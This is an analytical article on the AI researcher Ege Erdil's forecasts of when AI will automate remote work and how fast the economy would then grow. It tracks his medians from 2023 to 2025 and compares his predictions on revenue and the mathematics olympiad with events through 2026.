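# Ege Erdil's AI forecasts, from Metaculus to Mechanize and Google DeepMind

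## Erdil's early forecasting and research at Epoch AI

Ege Erdil is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and forecaster. He has long expected AI to take over human work later than most people who study the question expect, and he expects the world economy to grow extremely fast once it does. Erdil was a computer science undergraduate in Ankara when he met Tamay Besiroglu, then doing graduate research in economics at Cambridge, on the chat server of Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Erdil knew more about economic growth and its history than almost any of Besiroglu's peers at Cambridge. Besiroglu later co-founded Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, and hired Erdil. Between 2022 and 2024 Erdil wrote or co-wrote at least six technical papers, listed on the bibliography page *Ege Erdil*, on subjects including the pace of improvement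 in AI algorithms and the energy limits of computer chips. In 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded the company Mechanize, and by November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

### How to read a median forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2060 may still see some chance of the event happening quite soon, and the half of their probability that falls after 2060 includes the chance that it never happens. If the event came in 2045, that alone would not refute the forecast, but it would count against the forecaster more if they had put little probability on the years up to 2045.

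In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each forecast when two milestones would be reached. Erdil's median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away. Erdil's median for humanity (or its descendants) using 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 was the year 2177. These medians are more than a century apart, so Erdil's forecasts are comparable with other people's only when they refer to the same milestone.

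In a podcast that Epoch released in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their expectations, and Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years for AI capable enough to drive 30% annual growth. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that the growth would follow, and so put the median for the growth itself at 20 years or slightly more. At 70% confidence, the chance of fast growth reaches one half only once the chance of the capability has reached 71%, even with no delay between them. If the confidence were 50% or lower, the growth would have no median date.

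### Metaculus and the account ege_erdil

In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, an earlier Metaculus question of this kind, Barnett asked whether world output would rise by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. In a 2024 copy of the page, the community forecast was 57%, with 165 forecasters taking part.

On a yes/no question like that one, each user enters a probability. On a question about a date or a quantity, the user enters a whole distribution. A forecast stands until the user changes it, and the "community prediction" is a median that takes account of when people forecast. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes scores based on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to the actual outcome. On the site's Baseline scale, a forecast of 50% earns zero. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132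 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 90% earns 85 or loses 232. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can therefore expect an average of 28 points from entering 80% but only 21 from entering 90%, so exaggerating lowers the expected score. A separate Peer score compares each user with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus averages both scores over the question's lifetime. Until late 2023, the main measure was an older points system that combined the two approaches.

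This works well for questions that settle soon. It is much less useful for judging someone who forecasts AI decades ahead, because a question about whether something will happen by 2060 can't settle as "no" until 2060.

Erdil's profile page on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Ege Erdil*, links to a Metaculus account. Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*, open to entries from February to April 2022, offered $6,500 for five essays on the future of AI. The judges gave two thirds of the weight to quality and one third to relevance. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* credits the user ege_erdil with two of the five winning essays.

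In one essay, Erdil estimated how quickly AI would transform the economy once it was widely deployed. Using a hyperbolic growth model, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, he estimated a delay of about three months. He gave a 50% chance that world output would double within one year before it ever doubled within four. In the other essay, he considered when growth would speed up at all. From the length of earlier phases of economic history, he estimated a median of about ten more doublings of the world economy before the next phase begins, which would take about 230 years at 3% annual growth. He argued that thinking the change likely within about 20 years would require evidence about six times as probable if the change is that near as if it is not, and that progress in AI was not strong enough evidence.

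By the spring of 2022, Erdil's forecasts already combined a distant date with a very abrupt change. Little else about the account's record is public. Metaculus gave no score or rank when it announced the prizes. The essay prizes don't measure accuracy, because the judges assessed the reasoning and neither forecast has come due.

The ten doublings are close to an estimate that Erdil recalled in the March 2025 podcast. He said that "many years ago", before looking into AI, his median estimate of the time until 30% annual growth might have been "200 years or something like that". He based it on what forecasters call the outside view, which relies on how often similar things have happened before and leaves aside the details of the case. This is a loose recollection of an undated opinion, so it doesn't belong in a series with his published forecasts, but it suggests that he once expected such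 growth to be very far off.

### The explosive growth paper

In September 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu published *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a long review, since revised, of how AI automation could affect economic growth. They call growth explosive when a year's world output exceeds 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, which rules out a mere recovery from a crash. At the roughly 3% a year typical since 1900, the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double every two or three years, according to earlier work by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also supported the paper.

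The simplest version of the argument needs no new technology. Let output Y depend on labour L and on capital K, meaning machines, buildings and computers:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here A is the level of technology. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Rich economies are now roughly in the second situation. They can use savings to buy more machines but not to increase their population, so each extra machine adds less than the last, and long-run growth depends on population and technology.

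If an AI system can do a worker's job, an economy can invest its savings in more workers as well as in equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price of one AI worker. They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. AI hardware at the time delivered around 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar, so enough hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000.

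Adding about $6,400 of other capital for that AI worker to use gives the fastest growth in the model. With A set to fit the US economy of 2019, the package costs about $21,400 and produces about $32,400 a year. If society saves 20% of the output, or $6,500, it can buy 0.3 of another package, so the economy grows by 30%. The new packages produce as much as the old ones and society saves the same share of their output, so growth stays at 30% a year.

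The growth rate depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as a high-end estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same calculation gives about 6% growth. The example also ignores depreciation. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year, society has to save around 40% of its income, as some East Asian countries have done. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a side case, but they also spread the price of their chips over three years of use, which makes the case with depreciation look more realistic.

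Technological progress strengthens the argument. Ideas get harder to find, and the US estimates in the paper imply that doubling research effort eventually raises A by only about 25%. But if AI can do research as well as other work, investment can double the workers, the machines and the research all at once. Output then rises about 2.5 times, on twice the inputs. There is more to reinvest for each unit of input than before, so the growth rate itself climbs. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this happens even when doubling workers and machines less than doubles output, provided the combined exponent on them stays above 0.68. (An exponent of 1 means that output exactly doubles.)

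Erdil and Besiroglu also consider partial automation, in which people must still do 10% of tasks while AI makes the other 90% almost free. If bottlenecks between tasks are fairly strong, the abundant output of the automated tasks raises total output tenfold, and moving all workers into the remaining tasks raises it tenfold again. This hundredfold rise happens only once, so growth would average 30% a year only if the whole rise took less than about 18 years. They trust this argument least because it assumes nearly unlimited AI labour, and they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

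### The objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow, and attach a verbal label, with a probability range, to the chance that each one blocks it. They give 10% to 33% to each of five:

- regulation
- shortages of inputs such as land and energy
- slow automation
- AI that its owners cannot trust to do what they intend
- official statistics that miss the growth

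They give each of the other four only a 1% to 10% chance: unexpectedly hard research, people's preference for goods and services from other people, the precedent of electricity and computers (which did not speed up growth), and the limits of physics.

They expect AI regulation to work something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. The economic and military rewards of AI would tempt governments to defect, and cheaper training would make a ban harder to enforce. They cite England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country and had given up by the 1840s. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because England was guarding a lead over its rivals and had no wish to hold back industry at home. They concede that the large physical footprint of AI training makes it easier to regulate than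 most software.

They answer the objection about scarce inputs mostly by arguing that there is plenty of room to expand. Built-up land covers around 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and by their figures energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the planet. Past experience alone would suggest a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. Their own estimate is well below that, partly because a growing stock of AI workers could produce a burst of growth anyway.

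In the model, untrustworthy AI has the same effect as incomplete automation, because people have to stay involved. If that leaves a quarter of all tasks to humans and the bottlenecks are severe, output rises only about eightfold, which might not be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu think both assumptions are pessimistic but don't rule them out.

Slow automation matters most for Erdil's later forecasts. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is about 12% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu say general-purpose robotics could plausibly lag, but they think full automation would take at most about 30 to 40 years from AI's first visible effect on the economy. They add that growth would be concentrated near the end of that period, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

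They estimate that if AI able to do most or all human tasks arrives this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They call anything under 20% unreasonably low. In the introduction, they make a stronger claim, giving roughly even odds that the automation and the growth both happen by 2100. The two estimates are consistent only if the automation itself is quite likely, a case they leave to other work.

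The overall figure also depends on a judgement about how the objections relate. If each of the five stronger objections has a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the four weaker ones has a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because if large numbers of AI workers turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That is reasonable, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't calculate how much it should raise the estimate, and it accounts for much of the gap between 27% and even odds.

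The probabilities concern what happens after AI can replace workers, so a forecaster can accept them whether that point is five years away or fifty. A longer wait even strengthens the argument. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace the $15,000 AI worker would cost less than $1,000 after a decade. In the simple model, cheaper workers mean faster growth, at least until land, energy or something else runs short. Two months after the paper came out, Erdil estimated that the automation of remote work was 40 years away. Someone who expects automation that late can still expect the world economy to double every two or three years once it happens.

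## The November 2023 forecast of 40 years

Erdil's forecast of 40 years comes from a three-hour written conversation on LessWrong with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI on making its models more capable. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, asked all three in what year AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. The question is about whether AI systems could do the jobs, not whether employers have replaced anyone, and it covers only remote jobs that existed in 2023.

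Erdil spread his probability very widely around that median. He gave a one-third chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175 years or never arrive. He gave a 6% chance of AGI by 2027, while Cotra gave 20% and Kokotajlo gave 50%. AGI normally means AI about as broadly capable as a person, but the three forecasters had no agreed definition.

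Kokotajlo asked why the remaining work should take 30 years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that he was mostly stating the odds he would bet at, and that they came from intuition.

### Erdil's reasons and the replies

Cotra and Kokotajlo worked from models in which the main unknown is how much computation it takes to train a capable enough AI. A rough estimate of that amount, combined with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, gives the date. Tom Davidson had extended this approach to model takeoff, meaning how fast AI advances once it can do most of the work of AI research.

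Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it had missed something important, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would assume a timescale suited to a technology that looks possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

The 40-year median therefore combines two forecasts and depends heavily on the weight given to each. Suppose the forecast event is very unlikely in the first few decades if the compute model is wrong. If the compute model gets half the weight, the overall probability can't reach 50% until the probability in Cotra's forecast is close to 100%. If the model gets two thirds of the weight, Cotra's probability has to reach 75%. If it gets 90%, hers has to reach only 56%, which happens close to her own median. Erdil did not present this arithmetic,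 but it shows how a moderate change in his confidence in the model could move his median by many years.

Much of his argument was against going far above 50%. He distrusted arguments for wild conclusions because he could imagine a compelling story on either side and found it hard to judge between them. He compared this to bettors who stake only part of what their own calculations recommend, since the market's odds may be more accurate than theirs. As an example of something he had missed, he said he had once treated an estimate of the computation performed by evolution as a solid upper limit on what training an AI could require. He later noticed that the estimate ignored a selection effect, because anyone making it must live where intelligence has evolved. The correction turned out to be unimportant, but he hadn't known that beforehand.

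Kokotajlo thought that building models and arguing about them was a better guide than how wild a conclusion seemed. Cotra objected that the compute approach is very broad, covering everything from agents built on language models to simulating evolution. She added that it was about the only approach that had brought earlier forecasters, such as Hans Moravec, anywhere near the right date. Erdil, who knew Moravec's forecast only second-hand, understood that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human-level performance by about 2010. If the true date was 2037, the wait would be 49 years instead of 22. Erdil also said he would expect more computation to produce more interesting AI even if it could never produce AGI, so the progress so far did not settle whether it could.

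His other main reason was that AI was bad at transfer, which means using what it has learned in one setting to master a very different one. Cotra gave the example of human brains, which evolved for hunting on the savannah but can run companies. Neither she nor Erdil expected AI to get much better at transfer in the next few years. Erdil thought the systems of 2033 would be excellent at some things and fail bizarrely at others. He cited reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe, though he admitted the example was anecdotal.

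Cotra thought developers could get around the problem by training AI directly on the work they most wanted done, especially AI research. She compared such an AI to a grizzly bear, which has instincts for catching salmon but would be hopeless in an office. She thought an AI with similar instincts for coding could speed up research enough to fix its other weaknesses within a few years. Kokotajlo expected this sooner. He thought GPT-4 was already not far from being a remote AI engineer, and that his team could work about ten times faster with such engineers. Erdil agreed that AI would help, but expected it to lose coherence over long chains of thought, struggle to debug complex code and lack good intuitions about which research to pursue.

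They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo said that projects overrun when people forecast by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody halves the slope of a steady trend to allow for this. He would add perhaps three years, not fifteen. Cotra said that doubt on almost any point makes a four-year forecast later, because it has so little room to move earlier. Erdil asked why the same was not true of twenty years. Cotra answered that big, difficult changes across a whole society have happened in 20 years far more often than in 4. She gave a 25% chance to a world at least as fast as Kokotajlo's and 15% to one at least as slow as Erdil's.

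Erdil's doubt about the compute model is a reason to spread probability over many decades, but it doesn't by itself support a date in the 2060s. That date also depends on how long he thought AGI would take if the model failed, and he offered little beyond intuition for that estimate.

Erdil said his timeline would move substantially closer to Cotra's if an AI trained on several kinds of video game could become decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour of play.

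### The median world

Kokotajlo had suggested that someone describe a future in which 2035 passes without AGI. Erdil described what he called his median world, but warned that he was so uncertain that it did not represent the range of outcomes he found plausible.

In Erdil's scenario, companies keep enlarging their training runs for perhaps 5 to 10 years, to between 10^28 and 10^30 arithmetic operations. Then supply constraints make further growth difficult, and software progress slows too. AI becomes valuable without transforming the economy, and in ten years the AI industry looks like the technology industry of 2023. Erdil would not be surprised if economic growth accelerated mildly. After that, engineers gradually remove the remaining defects until AI is better than people at everything.

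Erdil predicted that AI would "maybe" win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years. It did so in less than two, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal standard, at the 2025 contest, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open research problems by October 2026. Many others made the same mistake. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

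### AI company revenue

The dialogue's revenue prediction was that individual labs might be making on the order of $30 billion a year in ten years. In his March 2025 podcast with Barnett, Erdil recalled the figure as "$30 or $100 billion", compared it with OpenAI's target of $100 billion in 2029, and concluded that he had said ten years for something likely to take five or six. The $100 billion figure appears in the dialogue only in an argument about how much economic value AI might produce if its capabilities stopped improving, so Erdil's error makes the forecast look better than it was.

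News reports often give annualized revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion annualized. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic therefore passed $30 billion in actual revenue for the year less than three years after the dialogue.

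OpenAI has probably passed it too, or soon will. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that its annualized revenue was above $40 billion in August, roughly double the level at the end of 2025. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. If annualized revenue rose fairly steadily between these dates, actual revenue for 2026 would be about $35 billion.

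Todd's figure of $100 billion by July 2026 is annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so it can't be compared with a prediction about one lab's yearly revenue. The figure itself seems sound, since Anthropic's annualized $68 billion for the third quarter and OpenAI's $40 billion in August add up to more than $100 billion, even with the lower figures for OpenAI.

Erdil had expected growth to slow as the labs got bigger, and there are now signs that it is slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. But the slowdown began only after Anthropic passed the figure Erdil gave for 2033.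 One more quarter of 47% growth would take Anthropic's annualized revenue to $100 billion.

The table compares the predictions for the median world with events up to early December 2026. The programming entry uses a measure from the evaluator METR, which rates software tasks by how long they take people.

| Prediction | Expected date | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | Perhaps by late 2028 | AI reached the gold standard in 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger | Early, by about three years |
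| Individual labs make about $30 billion a year | About 2033 | Anthropic made $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026, as ABC News reported | Early, by about seven years |
| Training runs of 10^28 to 10^30 operations | 2028 to 2033 | The period has not begun | Undecided |
| Growth in computation and software progress both slow | After those runs | Not yet due | Undecided |
| AI handles more complicated programming without mistakes | Within about ten years | AI reached 80% reliability on three-hour tasks in April 2026, as Todd notes | Undecided, because "without mistakes" is vague |
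| More reliable image generation | Within about ten years | Erdil set no standard | Undecided |
| AI cannot manage an AI lab or do all of an engineer's work there | Still true in 2030 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| AI is valuable but does not transform the economy | Still true in about 2033 | Todd finds no large effect on output or employment by October 2026 | Undecided, consistent so far |

Two events came early and none came late, partly because the predictions are being checked in 2026. An event predicted for 2028 or 2033 can already have happened early, but it can't yet be late. The date of the check doesn't explain the size of the errors as easily, since both events arrived about three times as fast as Erdil expected.

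### The reviews of early 2025

In early 2025 a commenter under the dialogue was already writing that progress looked substantially faster than in Erdil's median world. Cotra called him Ryan in her reply and grouped him with engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so he is almost certainly Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. He noted that OpenAI's revenue was $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. On that trend OpenAI would make around $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue instead of ten. He also expected olympiad gold in 2025. Both forecasts have held up well.

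Greenblatt also thought Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, although he wasn't sure what they were. He was thinking of a scenario from the dialogue in which a widely used general-purpose AI agent appears in late 2024 and superintelligence in late 2026. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median for AGI had been 2027. He added that AI had improved faster than he expected on tests of agency (the ability to carry out long tasks competently), but that big new models had arrived more slowly.

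Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario of very rapid progress, which also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. That is a smaller error than Erdil's, and in the other direction. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. Todd points out that it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

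Erdil reviewed his predictions in the March 2025 podcast. He said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics, where he thought he had expected olympiad gold to take perhaps twice as long as it would. In hindsight, his forecast was closer to three times as long. He had also been too pessimistic about revenue, which he considered the more informative mistake. He expected OpenAI to make about $12 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, which was perhaps three times the figure for 2023.

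He preferred revenue because it is a more objective measure and closer to what he was trying to forecast. Mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy. Research may depend on mathematics, but it also depends on many other things, so automating mathematics alone would not speed up growth much.

Revenue shows that customers find AI useful enough to pay for, but it is little evidence of how many kinds of work AI can do. In her own review, Cotra said that AI had improved at software tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and that her timelines had become substantially shorter. She had also expected an agent good enough to book her flights and do simple shopping, but it had not arrived. Programmers were getting far more out of AI than other people were, so a lab could earn tens of billions of dollars largely from programming and still be a long way from AI that can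 do 99% of remote jobs.

Barnett asked Erdil whether a forecaster whose forecast gets shorter with every piece of news should anticipate more such news and shorten it all the way now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to conclude that it was biased. This is a fair answer after one revision, but it gets weaker each time he revises in the same direction.

### What the early misses can show

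If everything on the way to the remote-work milestone came three times as fast as Erdil expected, his forecast of 40 years would shrink to about 13, which was Cotra's forecast. He shortened it only to 30 years. In a comment under the dialogue in early 2025, he explained that coherence over long tasks, agency and similar abilities were improving at about the rate he had expected. If those abilities are holding automation back, success in mathematics is weak evidence of how long automation will take.

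The misses are evidence about whether the compute model is right. Suppose such fast progress was twice as likely if the model is right as if it is missing something important. Erdil's 50% probability that the model is right would then rise to 67%, and by the earlier arithmetic his median would move earlier, to the date when Cotra's forecast reached 75%. If fast progress was only 1.2 times as likely, the 50% would rise to 55%, and his median would be the date when Cotra's forecast reached 92%. Erdil said he expected impressive results either way, which suggests the 1.2 figure. But he had not expected results this impressive this soon, and in his median world scaling alone falls short.

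Erdil later wrote, in another exchange with Kokotajlo, that his predictions about the rate of progress had been consistently too pessimistic about the median outcome because he was hedging against scaling hitting a bottleneck. He judged that progress had been at roughly the 75th to 80th percentile of what he expected in late 2023, with higher percentiles meaning faster progress. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by that much about once in every four or five cases, so one such surprise is weak evidence against the method. Mathematics and revenue hardly count as two separate surprises, since better models contributed to both.

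None of this can show that the 40-year median was wrong, because the milestone could still arrive in the 2060s. Kokotajlo's median date is much sooner, in late 2027. The two men also discussed a possible bet on when AI assistants would let Kokotajlo, who doesn't write code, run most of his machine-learning experiments without engineers. By Kokotajlo's account, he thought this would probably happen within 4 years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15.

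## The 2025 forecast of 30 years and the founding of Mechanize

By the spring of 2025 Erdil expected AI to take over remote work sooner than he had in 2023, but within a month he gave two quite different dates. In the March podcast, Erdil and Barnett compared their median estimates of how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years. Erdil's was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil said it would take 30 years for AI to be able to do any job that could in principle be done remotely.

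In April Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu and asked when AI would be able to replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, by which he meant AI doing "literally everything" a remote worker does, though Patel headed that section "AGI will take another 3 decades". On 26 April, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) again gave a median of about 20 years, and put the chance of it happening within ten years at 30%.

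| Date of forecast | Milestone | Erdil's median | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years | 2063 |
| March 2025 | AI can do any job that could be done remotely | 30 years | 2055 |
| March 2025 | Growth above 5% for a couple of years running | 35 years | 2060 |
| April 2025, interview | AI can do "literally everything" remote | About 20 years | 2045 |
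| April 2025, essay | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years | 2045 |

The difference in wording can't explain the drop from 30 years to 20, because "literally everything" is at least as demanding as "any job". Erdil didn't say what had changed. He set out his calculations in the essay, so 2045 is the better date to hold him to.

### Repeated updates

In less than 18 months, Erdil had moved his date for remote work 18 years closer. He had not yet made the last of these revisions when Barnett asked him in the podcast about updating all the way at once, so he could say that he had revised too rarely to suspect a bias. Barnett, who had once expected very fast growth only late in the 21st century, suggested that they might have started from different forecasts and moved in the same direction.

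Erdil, however, saw OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a modest reason to expect slower progress. It was less impressive than he had expected, and it was larger and more expensive to run.

A forecaster can shorten a forecast several years in a row without having made a mistake. Suppose that each year there is an 80% chance that scaling keeps working, which brings the date a little closer, and a 20% chance that it stalls, which pushes the date much further away. A forecaster who weighs both possibilities correctly has about an even chance of shortening the forecast three years in a row. Barnett's objection is therefore strong only if Erdil was giving too much weight to a stall. Erdil later admitted that hedging against a bottleneck had made him too pessimistic about the median, which suggests that he was.

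### Why agency matters more than mathematics

Erdil kept a long forecast despite the rapid progress partly because of the skills employers pay for. Most jobs require people to do fairly simple things competently, and to notice when a plan has failed and change it. He thought these skills mattered far more to the economy than mathematics.

He also thought people with short timelines underestimated how complex jobs are. He told Patel that booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time, so automating it would not automate the job. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *You Better Mechanize*, a long critique of the interview, that if AI can do 90% of the work, an employer can keep one worker in ten to do the rest and dismiss the other nine. Erdil's growth paper supports part of this reply, since output in its example of partial automation rises enormously even though people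 still do 10% of the tasks.

Erdil used Moravec's paradox to explain why agency should be hard for machines. The paradox is that skills almost all humans share are often harder for machines than skills few humans have. The usual explanation is that evolution has had a very long time to improve abilities such as movement and perception, and hardly any time to improve algebra. Erdil added that if people differ little in an ability, evolution has probably refined it, and it will be hard for a machine to match.

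He used chess to illustrate the opposite case. Improving chess programs from 1200 Elo, the level of a middling club player, to 2800, that of a world champion, took about 100,000 times more computing power, yet people's brains differ very little in size or energy use. Erdil concluded that evolution had never selected strongly for chess, which left room for huge accidental differences between players. Barnett's contrasting example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and nobody does thousands of times better than average.

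Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions. The chess figures show how much an unrefined skill can vary, but they don't measure how difficult agency is. A narrow range between the worst and best people also complicates a long forecast, because AI that comes close to the worst may overtake the best soon afterwards. Slow progress before that point would then be poor evidence about when it will happen. Erdil expected agency to improve suddenly at some stage but saw no way to tell when.

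Patel objected that, by the same paradox, AI should pick up long-term planning quickly. He argued that this ability must have evolved recently, since it is a large part of what separates people from other animals. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals and have many of the skills a worker needs. He thought people surpassed them mainly because language and culture let people learn from much better data, and that giving AI the abilities animals have might be enough for AGI.

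### The search for a trend

The third step in Erdil's argument was that agency had improved slowly. In about five years, AI had gone from being worse at programming than almost any human programmer to competing with the best in programming contests. He saw no comparable progress in agency. His favourite example was Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had been trained on so many guides to the game that it could probably have told a stuck player how to get through the Mount Moon cave, but it took about 72 hours to find its own way out.

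He also described a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who looks for the limits of language models. One of several numbered files contains a password, and opening a file costs a dollar. The model is told that if it opens an empty file, every lower-numbered file is empty too. This can only be true if the password is in the highest-numbered file, yet even reasoning models opened files at random. The task is short, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the error. Barnett expected developers to fix this kind of error within a few years, while Erdil expected it to take longer.

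Patel offered METR's measurements as the missing trend. The length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and at that rate AI would be doing tasks of a month or more by 2030. Erdil objected that METR has to choose compact tasks with a clear measure of success, whereas a real researcher works in a huge codebase from vague instructions.

Barnett tried counting abilities instead. AI had become good at complex games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such abilities were left, they might take 10 to 15 years. Erdil pointed out that the first three had required about a billionfold increase in computing power, and he expected only a little more than a thousandfold increase by 2030. On that basis, AI would gain one more major ability by then. He guessed it would be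 something other than agency, perhaps handling long contexts or images and sound.

Even so, he gave a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. He thought the breakthrough was more likely to come in the next five years than in any later five-year period, because computing power would be growing fastest then.

### Two calculations behind 2045

In the essay, Erdil chose to extrapolate the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of US wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled that up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, and got about $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but would take centuries if it kept rising by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023.

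Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He added that the 30% figure affects the exact date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would push automation decades away.

That last claim is too strong. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. All seven take 26 years if growth slows by 30% with each doubling, but only 12 if it slows by 15%.

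The slowdown Erdil expected has been hard to see so far. In April 2025 he put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year and said he would be surprised if it doubled every year for eight years. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had combined annualized revenue of nearly $120 billion. Even starting from $30 billion, that is almost two doublings in a year and a half.

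Erdil's other calculation concerned computing power. He expected AI at first to need at least as much as the brains of the people it replaced. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched the brains of only about 4 million people. If chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate, and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, then in 20 years they would provide about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined.

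This is reasoning from first principles, which Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts with extrapolating from AI's current abilities. The best-known example of this approach is futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which he based on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the falling price of chips. Erdil asked when machines could match all human brains combined, rather than a single brain as Kurzweil had.

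But remote workers are only part of humanity. If one person in ten does work that could be remote, matching their brains would take only about a hundredth of the computing power in Erdil's 2045 example. With steady growth from the 2024 level, the world would reach that amount about nine years earlier, in the mid-2030s. Erdil could reply that matching the workers' brains is a minimum, since AI may use computing power less efficiently than people do. Even so, the calculation is compatible with a date much closer to Barnett's.

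### The argument in 2026

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and Todd could find no large effect on output or employment. This fits Erdil's view that mathematical ability adds little to growth by itself. It doesn't favour his dates over Barnett's, because Barnett hadn't expected growth above 5% before about 2035 either. Companies also take time to adopt new tools, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a large effect.

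The mathematical results weaken one of Erdil's supporting arguments. He had told Patel that he had never seen a reasoning model, despite its vast knowledge, produce a concept that a human mathematician would find even slightly interesting. He took this as a sign that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to be original. But as he had also said in the podcast, mathematicians often prove difficult theorems by introducing new concepts, so it is hard to solve that many open problems without some originality.

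Agents are a bigger problem for Erdil's argument. By the end of 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This requires planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, which is most of what he meant by agency. He had thought AI would probably gain some other ability first.

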